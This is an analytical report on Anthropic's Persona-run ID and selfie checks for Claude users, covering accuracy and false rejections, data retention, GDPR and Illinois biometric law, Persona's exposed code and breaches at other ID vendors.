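A 2024 study by the US General Services Administration, which runs the government's login service, tested five complete ID-and-selfie systems on about 4,000 people. Two treated all groups about equally. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that another wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. One system performed poorly for nearly everyone, with a false negative rate of 53.1%, according to Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective*. The study didn't name its vendors, but an earlier agency document listed six for it, and Persona wasn't among them.

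### The decision, and what a failure means

Persona marks each check as "passed", "failed" or "not applicable". Only the checks that the client company has made compulsory affect the overall result, so the same photos could pass at one company and fail at another. The software can accept the user, decline them or send the case to a person for review, and Persona says most decisions take 5 to 10 seconds. Anthropic hasn't said whether anyone reviews a failure before the user hears about it.

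How much Anthropic can learn about a user from a failed check depends on how many of the people taking it are impostors, meaning people who use a forged document or someone else's. Suppose 100,000 people take a check that stops 95% of impostors and wrongly fails 2% of honest users. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Claude's check.

| | 5% are impostors | 0.5% are impostors |
|---|---|---|
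| Impostors who fail | 4,750 | 475 |
| Honest users who fail | 1,900 | 1,990 |
| Everyone who fails | 6,650 | 2,465 |
| Honest share of failures | 29% | 81% |
| Impostors who pass | 250 | 25 |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. In the second, four out of five people who fail have done nothing wrong, because there are so many more honest people whom the check can fail by mistake.

If p is the share of impostors, s the share of them that the check stops, and f the share of honest users that it wrongly fails, then:

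honest share of failures = (1 − p) × f ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

With these values of s and f, more than half of the failures are honest users when impostors make up less than about 2% of the people checked.

Anthropic hasn't published any of the three numbers. If it mostly checks accounts that already look suspicious, as its spokesperson said in June, p may be fairly high and a failure may be useful evidence of fraud. If "routine platform integrity checks" reach many ordinary users, p is probably low, and Anthropic should treat a failure as a reason to look again, not as evidence of fraud.

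The 2% may be too low. An honest user has to pass the document test, the liveness check and the face comparison, and the wrongful failures add up. Idemia's liveness system met all the government's minimum standards while wrongly rejecting 4.8% of real people at that step alone. The 95% may be too high, at least for forgeries. Someone who puts their own photo on a fake ID will pass the face comparison and the liveness check, because the face is theirs and they are really there. Only the document test can catch them, and most products did badly on it.

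### Failed attempts, and who gets shut out

Anthropic gives users several tries to pass the check and says that a new photo in better lighting or a different government ID fixes most failures. Persona separates poor pictures from suspected fraud, and if a picture is too blurry, it gives the user a hint for taking a better one. University of Michigan's *Succeeding with Persona ID Verification* (2025), a guide for students and staff who use Persona's check to recover an account, suggests laying the ID on a flat surface with a contrasting background and turning the head slowly for the selfie.

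Retries help both honest people and impostors. If attempts were independent, an impostor with a 5% chance of passing each one would have about a 14% chance over three tries. In practice they aren't independent, because a bad forgery or a cracked licence has the same flaws each time. Persona lets its customers limit the number of retakes, presumably because retries help impostors. Anthropic doesn't publish its limit.

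A user who runs out of attempts can fill in a help form, and Anthropic says it will "take a look". Persona can't re-run a check or override the result. Anthropic doesn't mention any way to verify without a photo ID.

The people most likely to get stuck are those who don't have the right document. Even an honest person can't pass if their licence has expired, if they've lost it and are carrying a paper replacement, or if their only ID is on their phone. Others have a valid ID but get stuck because the card is too worn to read or they don't have a phone with a working camera.

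Some people have everything the check requires and still struggle to pass it. Seamus, the blind user in Colorado, had trouble positioning his face for Yoti's age check, and a selfie that requires head turns could cause similar problems. People whose faces have changed since their ID photo are also at a disadvantage, as are people with darker skin if the system is one of those that are less accurate for them. Nobody outside Anthropic and Persona can say how many Claude users fall into these groups, because neither company has published failure rates for the check.

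### What a pass proves

Passing a photo ID and selfie check is good evidence that the person in front of the camera is the person pictured on a genuine-looking document, but weaker evidence that a government issued that document.

It doesn't show where the person lives. Some licences print an address, but people move.

The selfie is tied to the account only because somebody was logged in when they took it. Anthropic normally has no earlier picture of the account holder to compare it with, so Mobile ID World went a little too far in writing that the selfie is meant to confirm that the person with the document is the account holder. If the $7 price quoted on Hacker News is right, the person in the selfie may be a stranger who never uses Claude again.

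The check also can't detect what a person intends to do. Someone planning fraud can have a valid passport, and Anthropic can still ban an account after its user has passed the check.

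## What data is collected, who holds it and which laws apply

Anthropic collects several kinds of data in an identity check, which it groups as Verification Data in the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. What it collects from a user depends on how the check is done. The list below comes from ConductAtlas' copy of the policy, and most of what is publicly known about where the data goes comes from Anthropic's help page.

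| Verification Data | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Image of the government ID | Persona holds it; Anthropic can view it |
| Information on the ID, such as its number and the date of birth | Persona extracts it; Anthropic hasn't said whether it keeps a copy |
| Photo or video of the user | Persona holds it; Anthropic can view it |
| Facial geometry templates | Presumably Persona, whose software compares the faces |
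| Result of the check, such as whether the user is old enough | Persona produces it; Anthropic receives it |

The policy lists the ID number and date of birth only as examples. A passport also shows a name, a nationality and usually a place of birth, and most US driving licences show a home address. Persona's software may also collect details of the camera and device, since it checks for virtual cameras. These details aren't on the policy's list and probably fall under its separate "Technical Information" category.

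The list dates from July. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026), Anthropic revised the policy again in September, adding 11 sentences and modifying two, so the list may have changed.

### Who holds the data

Anthropic says that Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie, and that Anthropic keeps no copies of the images. Anthropic's staff can open a user's verification record through Persona's platform, for instance when the user appeals a ban.

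That promise covers images but not the name, ID number, date of birth or template, any of which could be in the record that staff can open. Anthropic presumably stores at least the result, because otherwise it couldn't tell which accounts had passed. To stop a banned person from coming back with a new email address, it would also need something that identifies the person, either in its own files or through a search of Persona's. Anthropic hasn't said whether it does this.

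In data protection law, the company that decides why and how to use personal data is the data controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a data processor. Anthropic says it is the controller and sets the rules for how the data is used and how long it's kept. Users can therefore ask Anthropic for a copy of their data or ask for it to be deleted, and Anthropic is responsible even though Persona holds the files. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the controller for European users is a subsidiary, Anthropic Ireland, while users elsewhere deal with the US parent company.

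SQ Magazine reported that Yoti handles the age checks, but Anthropic's help page describes only Persona. Seamus, who photographed his state ID for Yoti, couldn't have learned from that page who would hold the picture.

### How the help page changed

Diffchecker's comparison shows that the clauses about data were the same on 21 June as on 13 April. By 30 August Anthropic had rewritten several of them, and the new wording was still there in early November.

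| Subject | April and June | Late August |
|---|---|---|
| Persona's role | Processes the data "on our behalf, under our instructions" | Not mentioned |
| Who is bound by contract | Persona | "Our fraud prevention partners" |
| What they may use the data for | Verification, and improving Persona's ability to prevent fraud | Verification and fraud prevention |
| Deletion | Within limits set by Anthropic and by law | Not mentioned |
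| Who shares the data | The user, Persona and Anthropic | The user, Anthropic and the fraud prevention partners |

In the spring version, Anthropic contradicted itself. It described Persona as a processor, which should use data only for the controller's purposes, but also let Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention, which helps Persona and its other customers. Under the GDPR, a processor that pursues its own purposes counts as a controller for that use.

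The later wording has two plausible readings. Anthropic may have withdrawn Persona's permission to improve its product with Claude users' IDs, which would be good for users. Or it may have widened the permission, because "fraud prevention" isn't limited to fraud on Claude. For instance, the page doesn't rule out a partner comparing a new user's face with the faces of people who had committed fraud at other companies. The second reading fits the rest of the edit somewhat better, since the company also removed the statement that Persona acts under Anthropic's instructions. But Anthropic hasn't explained the change, and the contracts aren't public.

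Anthropic writes "partners" in the plural on the page but names only Persona, though Yoti may be another. In July it had already changed its privacy policy in a way that would cover more partners. The January version allowed it to disclose personal data to service providers and business partners for purposes such as hosting and auditing. In July it added the prevention of fraud and abuse to these purposes, and wrote that it might also receive data from these companies. Anthropic refers users who want the companies' names and locations to its online "Trust Center".

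By September the sentence on deletion was gone, and users no longer had the public assurance they had in June that Persona was bound by limits on storage. Persona's contract may still require deletion, and European law limits storage whatever Anthropic puts on a help page.

Both versions open with the statement that Anthropic uses verification data only to confirm who the user is, "and not for any other purposes". Taken literally, this was wrong in April and is still wrong. Improving Persona's fraud prevention was another purpose, and so is fraud prevention in general. Further down the page, Anthropic adds a purpose of its own, meeting its "legal and safety obligations". The privacy policy also allows it to use Verification Data to administer accounts, enforce its terms and investigate security problems. Anthropic could fairly say that it does all these things by confirming someone's identity,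 but most people wouldn't understand "only" that way.

### How long the data is kept

Anthropic has not published a retention period for Verification Data. The State of AI reported in June that the privacy policy gave none for IDs, selfies, videos or facial geometry templates, and that Anthropic's spokesperson did not say when the data would be deleted. Roblox, another Persona customer, says its users' images are deleted immediately after processing.

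Anthropic does not publish how long a scan of a user's passport is kept, although it publishes retention periods for other data. It removes deleted conversations from its back-end systems within 30 days, and it keeps chats for five years if the user has agreed to let it train models on them.

A reviewer who handles an appeal may need to see the ID, and a record of who failed could help catch a forger who tries again. These reasons for keeping data don't apply equally to every field. A face template is needed only for the few seconds it takes to compare two faces, unless someone wants to recognise the face again later. The result of an age check can stay on an account for years without revealing much. Anthropic could answer a good part of the criticism by publishing a separate retention period for each field.

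### Linking conversations to a legal name

The most serious privacy objection concerns the conversations in the account more than the passport. People ask Claude about symptoms, debts, failing marriages, legal trouble and their employers' misconduct. Someone on the Free plan may have done this under an email address that doesn't contain their name. Once they pass an identity check, a record connects those conversations to their legal name, date of birth and face.

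Judging by Anthropic's description, Persona gets the ID but not the chats, so a thief who broke into Persona's systems would get IDs but no conversations. Splitting the data this way protects users much less from Anthropic itself, or from anyone who can compel Anthropic, because Anthropic has the chats and can open the verification record.

How much the check adds depends on what Anthropic already knew about the user. Subscribers who pay with a card in their own name were never very anonymous, and investigators can often trace an internet connection. For these subscribers, the check mainly makes it harder to claim that somebody else was using the account. Free users who had avoided giving their names, such as the imagined whistleblower in the Hacker News thread, lose the most anonymity.

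Linking a Claude account to a verified identity could matter in court, because prosecutors who want to use a chat as evidence have to show who wrote it, and verification makes that easier. PPC Land reports that in February 2026 the US Department of Justice argued that attorney-client privilege, the rule that protects what people tell their lawyers, does not cover conversations with Claude. The department cited Anthropic's collection of data and the possibility that the company would disclose it to the government.

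Another clause in the privacy policy strengthens the objection for some users. When Anthropic's systems flag a conversation as harmful or as a possible policy breach, Anthropic separates the text from the user's account identifier before using it to train its safety systems. But it reserves the right to reconnect them to enforce its rules. If the user has verified their identity, this also links the conversation to their legal name. Anthropic's spokesperson says that most people asked to verify have flagged accounts, so verified users and users with flagged conversations probably overlap.

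### What Anthropic's assurances cover

In response to these worries, Anthropic says it does not train its models on identity data, collect more than it needs, or share the data for marketing or advertising. It says it shares the data beyond its verification partners only when legally required to respond to valid legal processes.

The privacy policy supports the assurance about training. Its table of the data Anthropic uses for each purpose doesn't list Verification Data under training models, improving the service or promoting it. This is better evidence than a help page, which Anthropic can edit without telling anyone. But the assurance covers only Anthropic's models ("our models"), and improving a partner's fraud detection could well involve training that partner's software.

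The claim to collect only the minimum is weakest for age checks, because a photo of a passport shows an ID number and usually a place of birth as well as the date of birth.

The assurance about legal process describes tighter limits on sharing a passport scan than the policy does. The policy lets Anthropic share personal data with governments, police or "other third parties" if it has a "good-faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary. Complying with the law is one permitted reason. The others include preventing serious harm to people or property, addressing fraud, and enforcing Anthropic's own terms, none of which requires a court order. The January policy was also broad, and allowed disclosure to regulators simply to assist their investigations, so the July policy wasn't clearly worse. Because the policy is the formal document, it is safer to assume that its wording applies.

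It also lets Anthropic pass on personal data in a merger or bankruptcy. The help page lists no such exception.

### European law

The GDPR applies to Anthropic's handling of data about Claude users in the European Union, and the United Kingdom has kept a very similar law. The GDPR's strictest rules cover "special categories" of data, which include health, religion and biometric data used to identify a person.

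A photo of a face becomes biometric data in this sense only when software processes it in a way that allows or confirms the person's unique identification. Claude's check does this when it turns the selfie and the ID portrait into facial geometry templates and compares them. A check that used only the document would probably fall outside the special category, and software that estimates age without identifying the person might too.

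To use special-category data, a company needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of a short list of exceptions. Anthropic relies on performing a contract and pursuing a "legitimate interest" for Verification Data, but these are only ordinary bases. Explicit consent is the exception that best fits a commercial selfie check. The exception for substantial public interest has to rest on a law, and Anthropic hasn't named one. The company seems to agree that consent fits best, because its policy gives consent as a basis "where you choose to verify your identity using biometric data".

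It is unclear whether the consent is valid. Tanya Chib, a technology lawyer quoted by PPC Land, objected that the policy doesn't address people who decline, because under the GDPR "consent is only valid where refusal carries no detriment". The limited evidence suggests that refusal does carry a detriment. The Russian press account of the verification prompt described users who couldn't get into Claude until they finished verification, and The State of AI relayed a Reddit user's April complaint that refusing had made a paid plan unusable.

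Consent to an ID check could be valid if Anthropic has good reason to suspend an account and offers the check as a way to appeal, which is how its spokesperson described the checks in June. A user who declines is then no worse off than if the offer had never existed. The case for valid consent is stronger if the user can also appeal without a face scan.

The answer works much less well for a "routine platform integrity check" on an account in good standing, because a user who refuses loses access they already had. European regulators' guidance on consent has rejected the kind of argument Anthropic could make here, that nobody has to use Claude and other chatbots exist. It would be better to offer an alternative that doesn't involve a template, such as having a person look at the document, but Anthropic doesn't mention one. Without it, consent to a compulsory selfie looks doubtful.

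PPC Land also reported that the policy lists "vital interests" among the legal bases for using Verification Data. This basis is normally for emergencies, such as giving a hospital an unconscious patient's medical history, and seems out of place for a passport check.

The table row covers many purposes, from fraud to legal compliance, and many kinds of data, including conversations. In July Anthropic added "to protect your safety or that of any other person" to the purposes and "vital interests" to the legal bases in that row. It was probably thinking of a user who tells Claude about a plan to hurt themselves or someone else. The same revision added Verification Data to the row, so the table can be read as if Anthropic thought a selfie check could save a life. Anthropic couldn't rely on vital interests for the templates anyway, because for special-category data the exception applies only when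 a person is incapable of consenting, and someone completing a selfie check plainly can consent. The table's main fault is that it doesn't show which basis applies to which kind of data.

The missing retention period is a simpler problem. When a controller collects people's data, the GDPR requires it to tell them how long it will keep the data, or at least how it will decide. Anthropic or Persona may do this on the screens users see during the check, but neither company has published those screens. If they don't, Anthropic needs to add this information.

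European users can ask Anthropic for a copy of their data, ask for its deletion and withdraw consent. Anthropic promises to respond within a month, or within three months if the request is complicated. The policy gives disconnecting a health app as an example of withdrawing consent. A similar example for face scans would be useful, particularly if it explained whether a user who withdraws consent after passing the check keeps their account.

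### Illinois law

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. Among state laws, companies most fear Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), because it lets individuals sue without showing actual harm. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, but leave enforcement to the state.

BIPA covers scans of face geometry and excludes photographs. A picture of a driving licence is therefore outside it, while a template made from the picture is inside. For data that it covers, a company has to:

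- publish a written policy with a retention schedule, and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first
- tell the person in writing, before collecting the data, that it is doing so, why, and for how long it will keep and use the data
- get a written release, which since 2024 can be an electronic signature.

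The law also forbids selling the data and restricts passing it on.

Anthropic's July policy partly meets these requirements. It mentions facial geometry templates and warns that they may count as biometric data in some places, but it doesn't include a retention schedule for them. That omission is also a problem in Europe, but the rule against it is clearer here. Whether users sign a valid release depends on the screens they see during the check. People who verified between April and early July have a stronger complaint about notice, because the privacy policy in force at the time had no Verification Data category.

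Anthropic could argue that BIPA's duties fall on Persona, which collects and holds the images. Anthropic's help page only partly supports that argument, because Anthropic also states there that it decides how long the data is kept. It also lists the templates among "data we will collect" in its privacy policy. Federal judges in Illinois have treated control over biometric data as a form of possession, so keeping the files on another company's servers may not be much of a defence.

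BIPA exempts financial institutions that are subject to federal financial privacy law, so a bank in Chicago can compare a customer's selfie with a licence without following its rules. Anthropic has adopted the banks' procedure but doesn't have this exemption, which people who defend Claude's checks as ordinary KYC sometimes overlook.

The Illinois law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if those are higher. The Next Web reported this as $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, so an employee who clocked in by fingerprint could have had hundreds of claims. The legislature changed this in August 2024, and a person can now recover damages only once for a company's repeated collection of the same biometric data by the same method.

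The amendment reduces how much a user can claim when a check allows retries. A user who needed three selfies to pass might have claimed $3,000 to $15,000 under the old rule, and can now claim $1,000 to $5,000. If Anthropic had unlawfully scanned 10,000 people in Illinois (an invented number, since it publishes none), damages for collection alone would still be between $10 million and $50 million. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a BIPA case.

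Biometric privacy suits are common. *Apple Face ID Lawsuit Claims Secret Eye Scans in Illinois* (Levine, 2026) describes one that seeks up to $5,000 per user from Apple. *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that an Illinois resident sued in October, alleging that Grok, a rival chatbot, collected and kept faceprints without written consent.

*Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей* (Topolskaya, 2026), published by the Russian marketing news site Sostav, relays a US report of a proposed class action that Anthropic faced under BIPA in November. The plaintiff, José Enrique Ortiz Colón, alleges that Anthropic made him upload his driving licence to get back into his account, then gained access to his device's camera and took his picture. He says the company didn't tell him beforehand how long it would keep the data or when it would destroy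 it. He also argues that the July privacy policy lacks specific retention periods. He wants to represent other people in Illinois whose biometric data Anthropic may have collected through Claude's checks.

His account of the order of events matches the one Anthropic's spokesperson gave in June, in which a user loses access and then shows ID to regain it. To win, he'll have to show that software scanned his face geometry, since a photograph alone isn't enough. Judging by Anthropic's description of its own data, that is fairly likely. His strongest claim seems to be the one about retention, because anyone can check whether a public retention schedule exists. Anthropic's best defense to the claim about notice may be the consent screens, if they showed him how long the data would be kept.

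## Persona's record and the risk of a leak

Persona earns its revenue by selling businesses software that checks who their customers are. Rick Song, its chief executive, and Charles Yeh, its chief technology officer, founded the San Francisco company in 2018 after working as engineers at Dropbox and Square, according to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups. Persona says in its *Security and Privacy Overview* that it does not sell anyone's data.

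In *Announcing Persona's $200M Series D*, Song (2025) listed banks, airlines, colleges, cities and football teams among Persona's customers, and named LinkedIn, Block and OpenAI. He wrote that Persona had processed more than 300 million verifications in 2024, roughly 820,000 a day. Persona also lists public organisations in 11 US states as customers. In *Partnership widens Persona IDV availability for US colleges*, Burt (2026) reported in September on an arrangement that lets colleges use Persona's checks in student aid and scholarship programmes.

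### The Founders Fund investment

Much of the distrust of Persona in April concerned Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm. Founders Fund led a $150 million round in September 2021 that valued Persona at $1.5 billion (Persona, 2021). It and Ribbit Capital led a $200 million round in April 2025 at a valuation of $2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Identity verification startup Persona raises $200M at $2B valuation* (2025). Critics worry that passports and face scans could end up at Palantir, the surveillance company that Thiel chairs.

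Founders Fund owns part of Persona, but shareholders don't normally get access to a company's customer files. In Biometric Update's *Persona pushes back against fears its age assurance tech isn't secure*, Persona said that Thiel "is not on our board, does not advise us" and has no role in its operations. That doesn't rule out another Founders Fund partner being on the board, as lead investors often have a seat, but directors normally see budgets and strategy, not passport scans. Persona also said that it shares no board members with Palantir and does no business with it. Neither Founders Fund nor Palantir appears on Persona's list of outside companies that may handle personal data. The list and the denials come from Persona itself, but critics haven't produced evidence that data went to either firm.

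Thiel is also an investor in Anthropic through the same fund, according to The Next Web, and SC Media described him as an investor in both companies. Someone who won't show Persona a passport because of Thiel therefore has the same reason not to tell Claude about their debts or their marriage. The objection is weak as an argument about who can see the passport. Refusing to do business with companies that make Thiel richer is coherent, but it would mean not using Claude at all.

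### The Discord trial

Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, announced in early February 2026 that it would put all accounts on teen-safety settings by default. Users would have to verify their age to get other features. Many objected immediately, and some pointed out that hackers had obtained ID images from a Discord contractor the year before.

The next day Discord clarified that only people who wanted access to age-restricted servers and channels would need to verify their age, and that it could work out most users' ages from information it already had. It promised that face scans would never leave the user's device and that its suppliers would delete ID documents quickly, "in most cases, immediately after age confirmation".

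An archived Discord support page told UK users that they might be part of an experiment in which Persona would process their information and store it for up to seven days. Persona would blur everything on an ID except the photo and date of birth. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reported that Discord had since deleted this text, and that it appeared to contradict the company's promises. Song told her that Persona had deleted the data immediately after each verification. Both statements could be true if seven days was a maximum, but users had no way to know that.

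Both companies told Gioino that the partnership had lasted less than a month and had ended before researchers found Persona's code online. If those dates are right, the exposed code can't have been the reason it ended. Discord said that few users had taken part. The Next Web wrote that Discord reversed course because users didn't want to share IDs with a firm tied to Thiel. PC Gamer's *Security researchers claim Persona, the provider behind Discord's UK age verification experiment* reports that Discord said only that it had concluded its testing. The short trial may just have ended as planned, but amid such a backlash the complaints probably influenced the decision.

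### What the exposed code showed

On 16 February Celeste, a security researcher who uses the handle vmfunc, and two colleagues published their research on Persona. According to The Rage, they found 2,456 publicly accessible files on a server authorised for US government use.

The files were source maps, which turn the compressed code that a website sends to a browser back into readable code. Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, wrote in *Post-incident review* that an engineer had set up a test site on 4 February and left the source maps switched on. The site was part of Persona's preparations for FedRAMP, the US government's security approval scheme for cloud services. Persona took the site down after 12 days online, 24 minutes after its security team heard about the blog post.

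Some of the claims that circulated afterwards went well beyond what the files showed.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Persona left readable code on a public server | Persona confirmed this |
| Its software offers 269 checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that links a person to terrorism or espionage | The code listed them, and Persona says they are options |
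| Persona ran all 269 checks on Discord users | Nothing published; Persona says no customer uses them all |
| Persona was connected to a surveillance product used by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency | The test site was called "onyx", like the product; Harris says the engineer named it after a Pokémon |
| Users' data leaked | Nothing published; Persona says the site held no customer data |

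The last denial is easy to believe, because source maps contain code, not customer records. Song told Gioino that the code was "already on every single person's device", since browsers download it in compressed form. He also said he didn't think it was good to have the readable version online. Celeste conceded that Persona had fixed the problem quickly.

Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) also reported that Persona could keep users' names, faces, ID numbers, phone numbers and device details for up to three years. Song replied on X that Persona keeps data only as long as necessary on its customer's behalf. Both can be true, because the customer chooses the period. The three-year figure may come from Illinois's biometric law, which sets the same maximum.

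The list of checks matters more to Claude users than the lapse that revealed it. If a client asks, Persona can search for a person's name in news reports or compare their face with those of politicians. Anthropic hasn't said whether it uses these options. Checking someone's age doesn't require them, but a company trying to keep out sanctioned people or foreign intelligence services might want them.

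Song's denial of ties to the government should also be dated, because it was unlikely to remain true for long. vmfunc (2026) published an email of 17 February in which he wrote that "a couple of agencies" were interested in identity checks for remote federal employees. He added that Persona did not want ICE or the government to use its technology for surveillance. Verifying a remote worker's identity is very different from surveillance. In March, Persona told Malwarebytes that it worked with no federal agency. *Persona's FedRAMP® Authorized status expands fraud prevention and identity verification options* (Chang, 2025), a company post updated after the decision, reports that on 10 April Persona received the FedRAMP approval it needed to sell to federal agencies more widely.

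### Leaks at other companies

As of early December 2026, the code exposure is the only security incident at Persona to have made the news, and no one has publicly reported a theft of Claude users' verification records. Other companies that store identity documents have lost large numbers of them. Those cases show that storing identity documents is risky in general, but they aren't evidence about Persona itself.

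The Discord theft that users remembered in February took place in 2025 at 5CA, which handled Discord's customer support, and did not involve Persona. Hackers took the government IDs of more than 70,000 people. Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025) explained that these people had appealed Discord's decisions about their age. The hackers also took some victims' IP addresses and limited billing information.

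Appeals are a weak point because support staff usually have to look at the document itself. Letting Anthropic's reviewers view IDs on Persona's platform is safer than collecting passport photos in a support inbox, since Persona can record who opened which file and withdraw access. Someone who stole a reviewer's login could still see whatever that reviewer could.

In June 2024, Techdirt's *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached* reported on an exposure at AU10TIX, which verified identities for Uber, TikTok and others. This case is closer to Persona's business. Administrator login details had been available online, and outsiders could have used them to reach people's documents without exploiting a software flaw.

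The largest case involved IDScan.net, a Louisiana company whose scanners read driving licences at car rental desks, cannabis shops and other businesses. On 1 September 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported on his site that a criminal marketplace called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian licences (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Nexus also advertised over 10 million identity cards and 3 million travel documents. The owner of Nexus had offered Krebs's own licence as a free sample.

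Krebs traced the scans through the dates in their filenames. He asked friends and relatives for permission to look them up, and the nine whose licences he found had all travelled on or near those dates. Several had rented cars from Hertz, which IDScan.net listed as a client. Some records included infrared and ultraviolet images, which IDScan.net's machines produce. The FBI opened an investigation the same day, and Nexus went offline soon after Krebs published.

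IDScan.net later confirmed in its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) that an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from 4 April to 2 September. It hasn't published the cause. The company posted its first notice on 4 September, but Smalley (2026) found in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* that the page included an instruction for search engines not to list it.

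The number of victims is uncertain. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that an official filing listed 13 million people, less than a tenth of the 153 million licences that Nexus advertised. Repeat scans of the same licence could explain part of the gap, but an average of 12 scans per person seems high. The seller may have exaggerated, or IDScan.net may not have identified everyone. Krebs thought the advertised figure was probably genuine, because an empty search on Nexus returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each.

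Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told Krebs that criminals could use the licences to open lines of credit. He also worried about people fleeing domestic violence and people in witness protection, who can't change their faces as easily as their names and addresses.

The intruder was inside IDScan.net's systems for five months, and the company learned of it only after the scans went on sale. The lack of reported thefts from Persona is therefore only mildly reassuring, because a theft could have gone unnoticed.

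### One store for many clients

Persona holds the ID images, so Anthropic doesn't need its own copy, and the images are stored separately from users' conversations. Persona also has more experience protecting identity documents than an AI company does, and it stands to lose more business if it fails to protect them.

The disadvantage is that Persona keeps documents for many clients, which makes it a more attractive target than any one of them. After the IDScan.net theft, Torpey (2026) called such collections "honey pots" in *Identity Verification Is Broken*. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has also raised concerns about the concentration of identity data at vendors, according to ID Tech Wire. Someone who broke into Persona to steal from a bank's customers might also get copies of Claude users' passports. Persona tells users that only the business that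 requested a check can access their information, but that rule restricts clients and wouldn't stop an intruder.

How many people a theft affects depends largely on how long the company keeps the images. Suppose 1,000 Claude users verify each day (an invented number) and an intruder has access for 151 days, as at IDScan.net. The intruder can take everything in the store on the first day and everything that arrives afterwards:

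people exposed = checks per day × (days kept + days of access)

Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps images. The intruder gets about 158,000 people's documents if Persona keeps them for seven days, and about 1.25 million people's if it keeps them for three years. Quick deletion exposes far fewer people, but it can't protect those who verify while the intruder is there.

Persona has a commercial reason to prefer longer storage. Contrary Research describes a system that lets people verify once and reuse the result with other companies that use Persona. That would save users from photographing their passport again for each company, but it only works if somebody keeps the verified details. It isn't clear whether Claude's check offers this kind of reuse.

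Persona also relies on other companies, called subprocessors in data protection law, to handle personal data. In late November 2026, it listed 17 outside firms and three of its own subsidiaries. It marks some as required and others as conditional, depending on which services a client chooses.

| Task | Companies | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure, image processing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud | Yes |
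| Databases and search | ClickHouse, MongoDB, Snowflake, Elasticsearch | Yes |
| Moving and analysing data | IBM (formerly Confluent), DBT, Sigma Computing | Yes |
| Network and security | Cloudflare | Yes |
| Data extraction and analysis | Anthropic, OpenAI, Groqcloud | Conditional |
| Document and device analysis | Resistant AI, FingerprintJS | Conditional |
| Card payments, text messages | Stripe, Twilio | Conditional |
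| Customer support and development | Persona's subsidiaries in Canada, the UK and Ireland | Conditional |

Persona doesn't specify which data each firm receives, and some probably never handle a passport image. Still, the list appears to conflict with Persona's *Security and Privacy Overview*, which says the company doesn't "allow access to third parties for any reason". Persona presumably doesn't count its suppliers as third parties, but a user reading that sentence would have no reason to expect 17 of them.

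Anthropic is itself on the list, for "Data extraction and analysis". This suggests that Persona can use Anthropic's AI models to read documents. If so, an ID image could pass through Anthropic's servers even though Anthropic keeps no copy for its own checks. Persona could also send a Claude user's details to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Neither Persona nor Anthropic has said whether Claude's checks use either Anthropic or OpenAI in this way.

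### What Persona's certificates cover

Persona's *Security and privacy are not a feature. They're our identity* displays a long row of certificates and standards. Some of the names, such as HIPAA and FERPA, are US laws on health and student records, and a company that cites them is claiming to comply. Others involve outside assessors:

- **SOC 2 Type II:** an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Persona (2022) wrote that its report covers security, availability and confidentiality.
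- **ISO 27001:** this certifies the company's system for managing information security. Persona (2022) said it would recertify every year.
- **Kantara:** this assesses identity checks against guidelines from NIST.
- **iBeta:** this laboratory tests liveness checks, so its certificate is about fooling the camera, not stealing the files.
- **FedRAMP Moderate:** the US government approved Persona's security for federal use in April 2026.

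These certificates have some value because they show that outsiders have examined Persona's procedures, which users can't do themselves. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 also require a company to think about who has access to what and how it would respond to a break-in.

Security certifications don't show that every server is set up correctly. Persona had held SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification for more than three years when its engineer left the source maps online. Harris admitted that the company had no clear rule about source maps on test sites and no automatic scan to find them. Persona has since banned them on all public sites and started blocking requests for them. Certification also doesn't show how long Anthropic keeps copies of users' passports.

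The FedRAMP approval is for Persona for Government, a separate version of Persona. Biometric Update's *Persona awarded FedRAMP Moderate authorization status* reported that this version runs on Google Cloud and encrypts stored data with AES-256, a widely used standard. Encryption protects files if someone steals a disk, but it does little against an intruder who logs in with an employee's password, because the system decrypts files for any authorised account. Claude users presumably go through Persona's commercial service, which the approval doesn't cover.

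## Account bans, appeals and the treatment of Russian and Chinese passports

After an identity check, a user may get back into Claude, fail and try again, or pass and still lose the account. A user who passes can lose the account because a genuine ID may show that they are 16, or lead Anthropic to conclude that they live somewhere it doesn't offer Claude.

Passing one ID check doesn't guarantee continued access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) described a user who passed a check on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and then lost the account.

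### The grounds for a ban

Anthropic had removed "account creation from an unsupported location" from its page on ID checks by late August, but on 23 November a separate help page, *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, still listed it as a ground for a ban. Anthropic's consumer terms also require users to follow its Supported Regions Policy, so breaking the location rule breaks the terms. After the edit, someone who read only the page on ID checks before photographing a Russian passport no longer saw a warning about location.

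Read literally, the phrase "account creation" covers someone who opened an account in Moscow but has since emigrated to Auckland and uses Claude only there. Anthropic hasn't said whether it applies the rule that way.

Under its *Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic may warn users or limit, suspend or end their access if it suspects they "may have violated" the policy.

### Appeals

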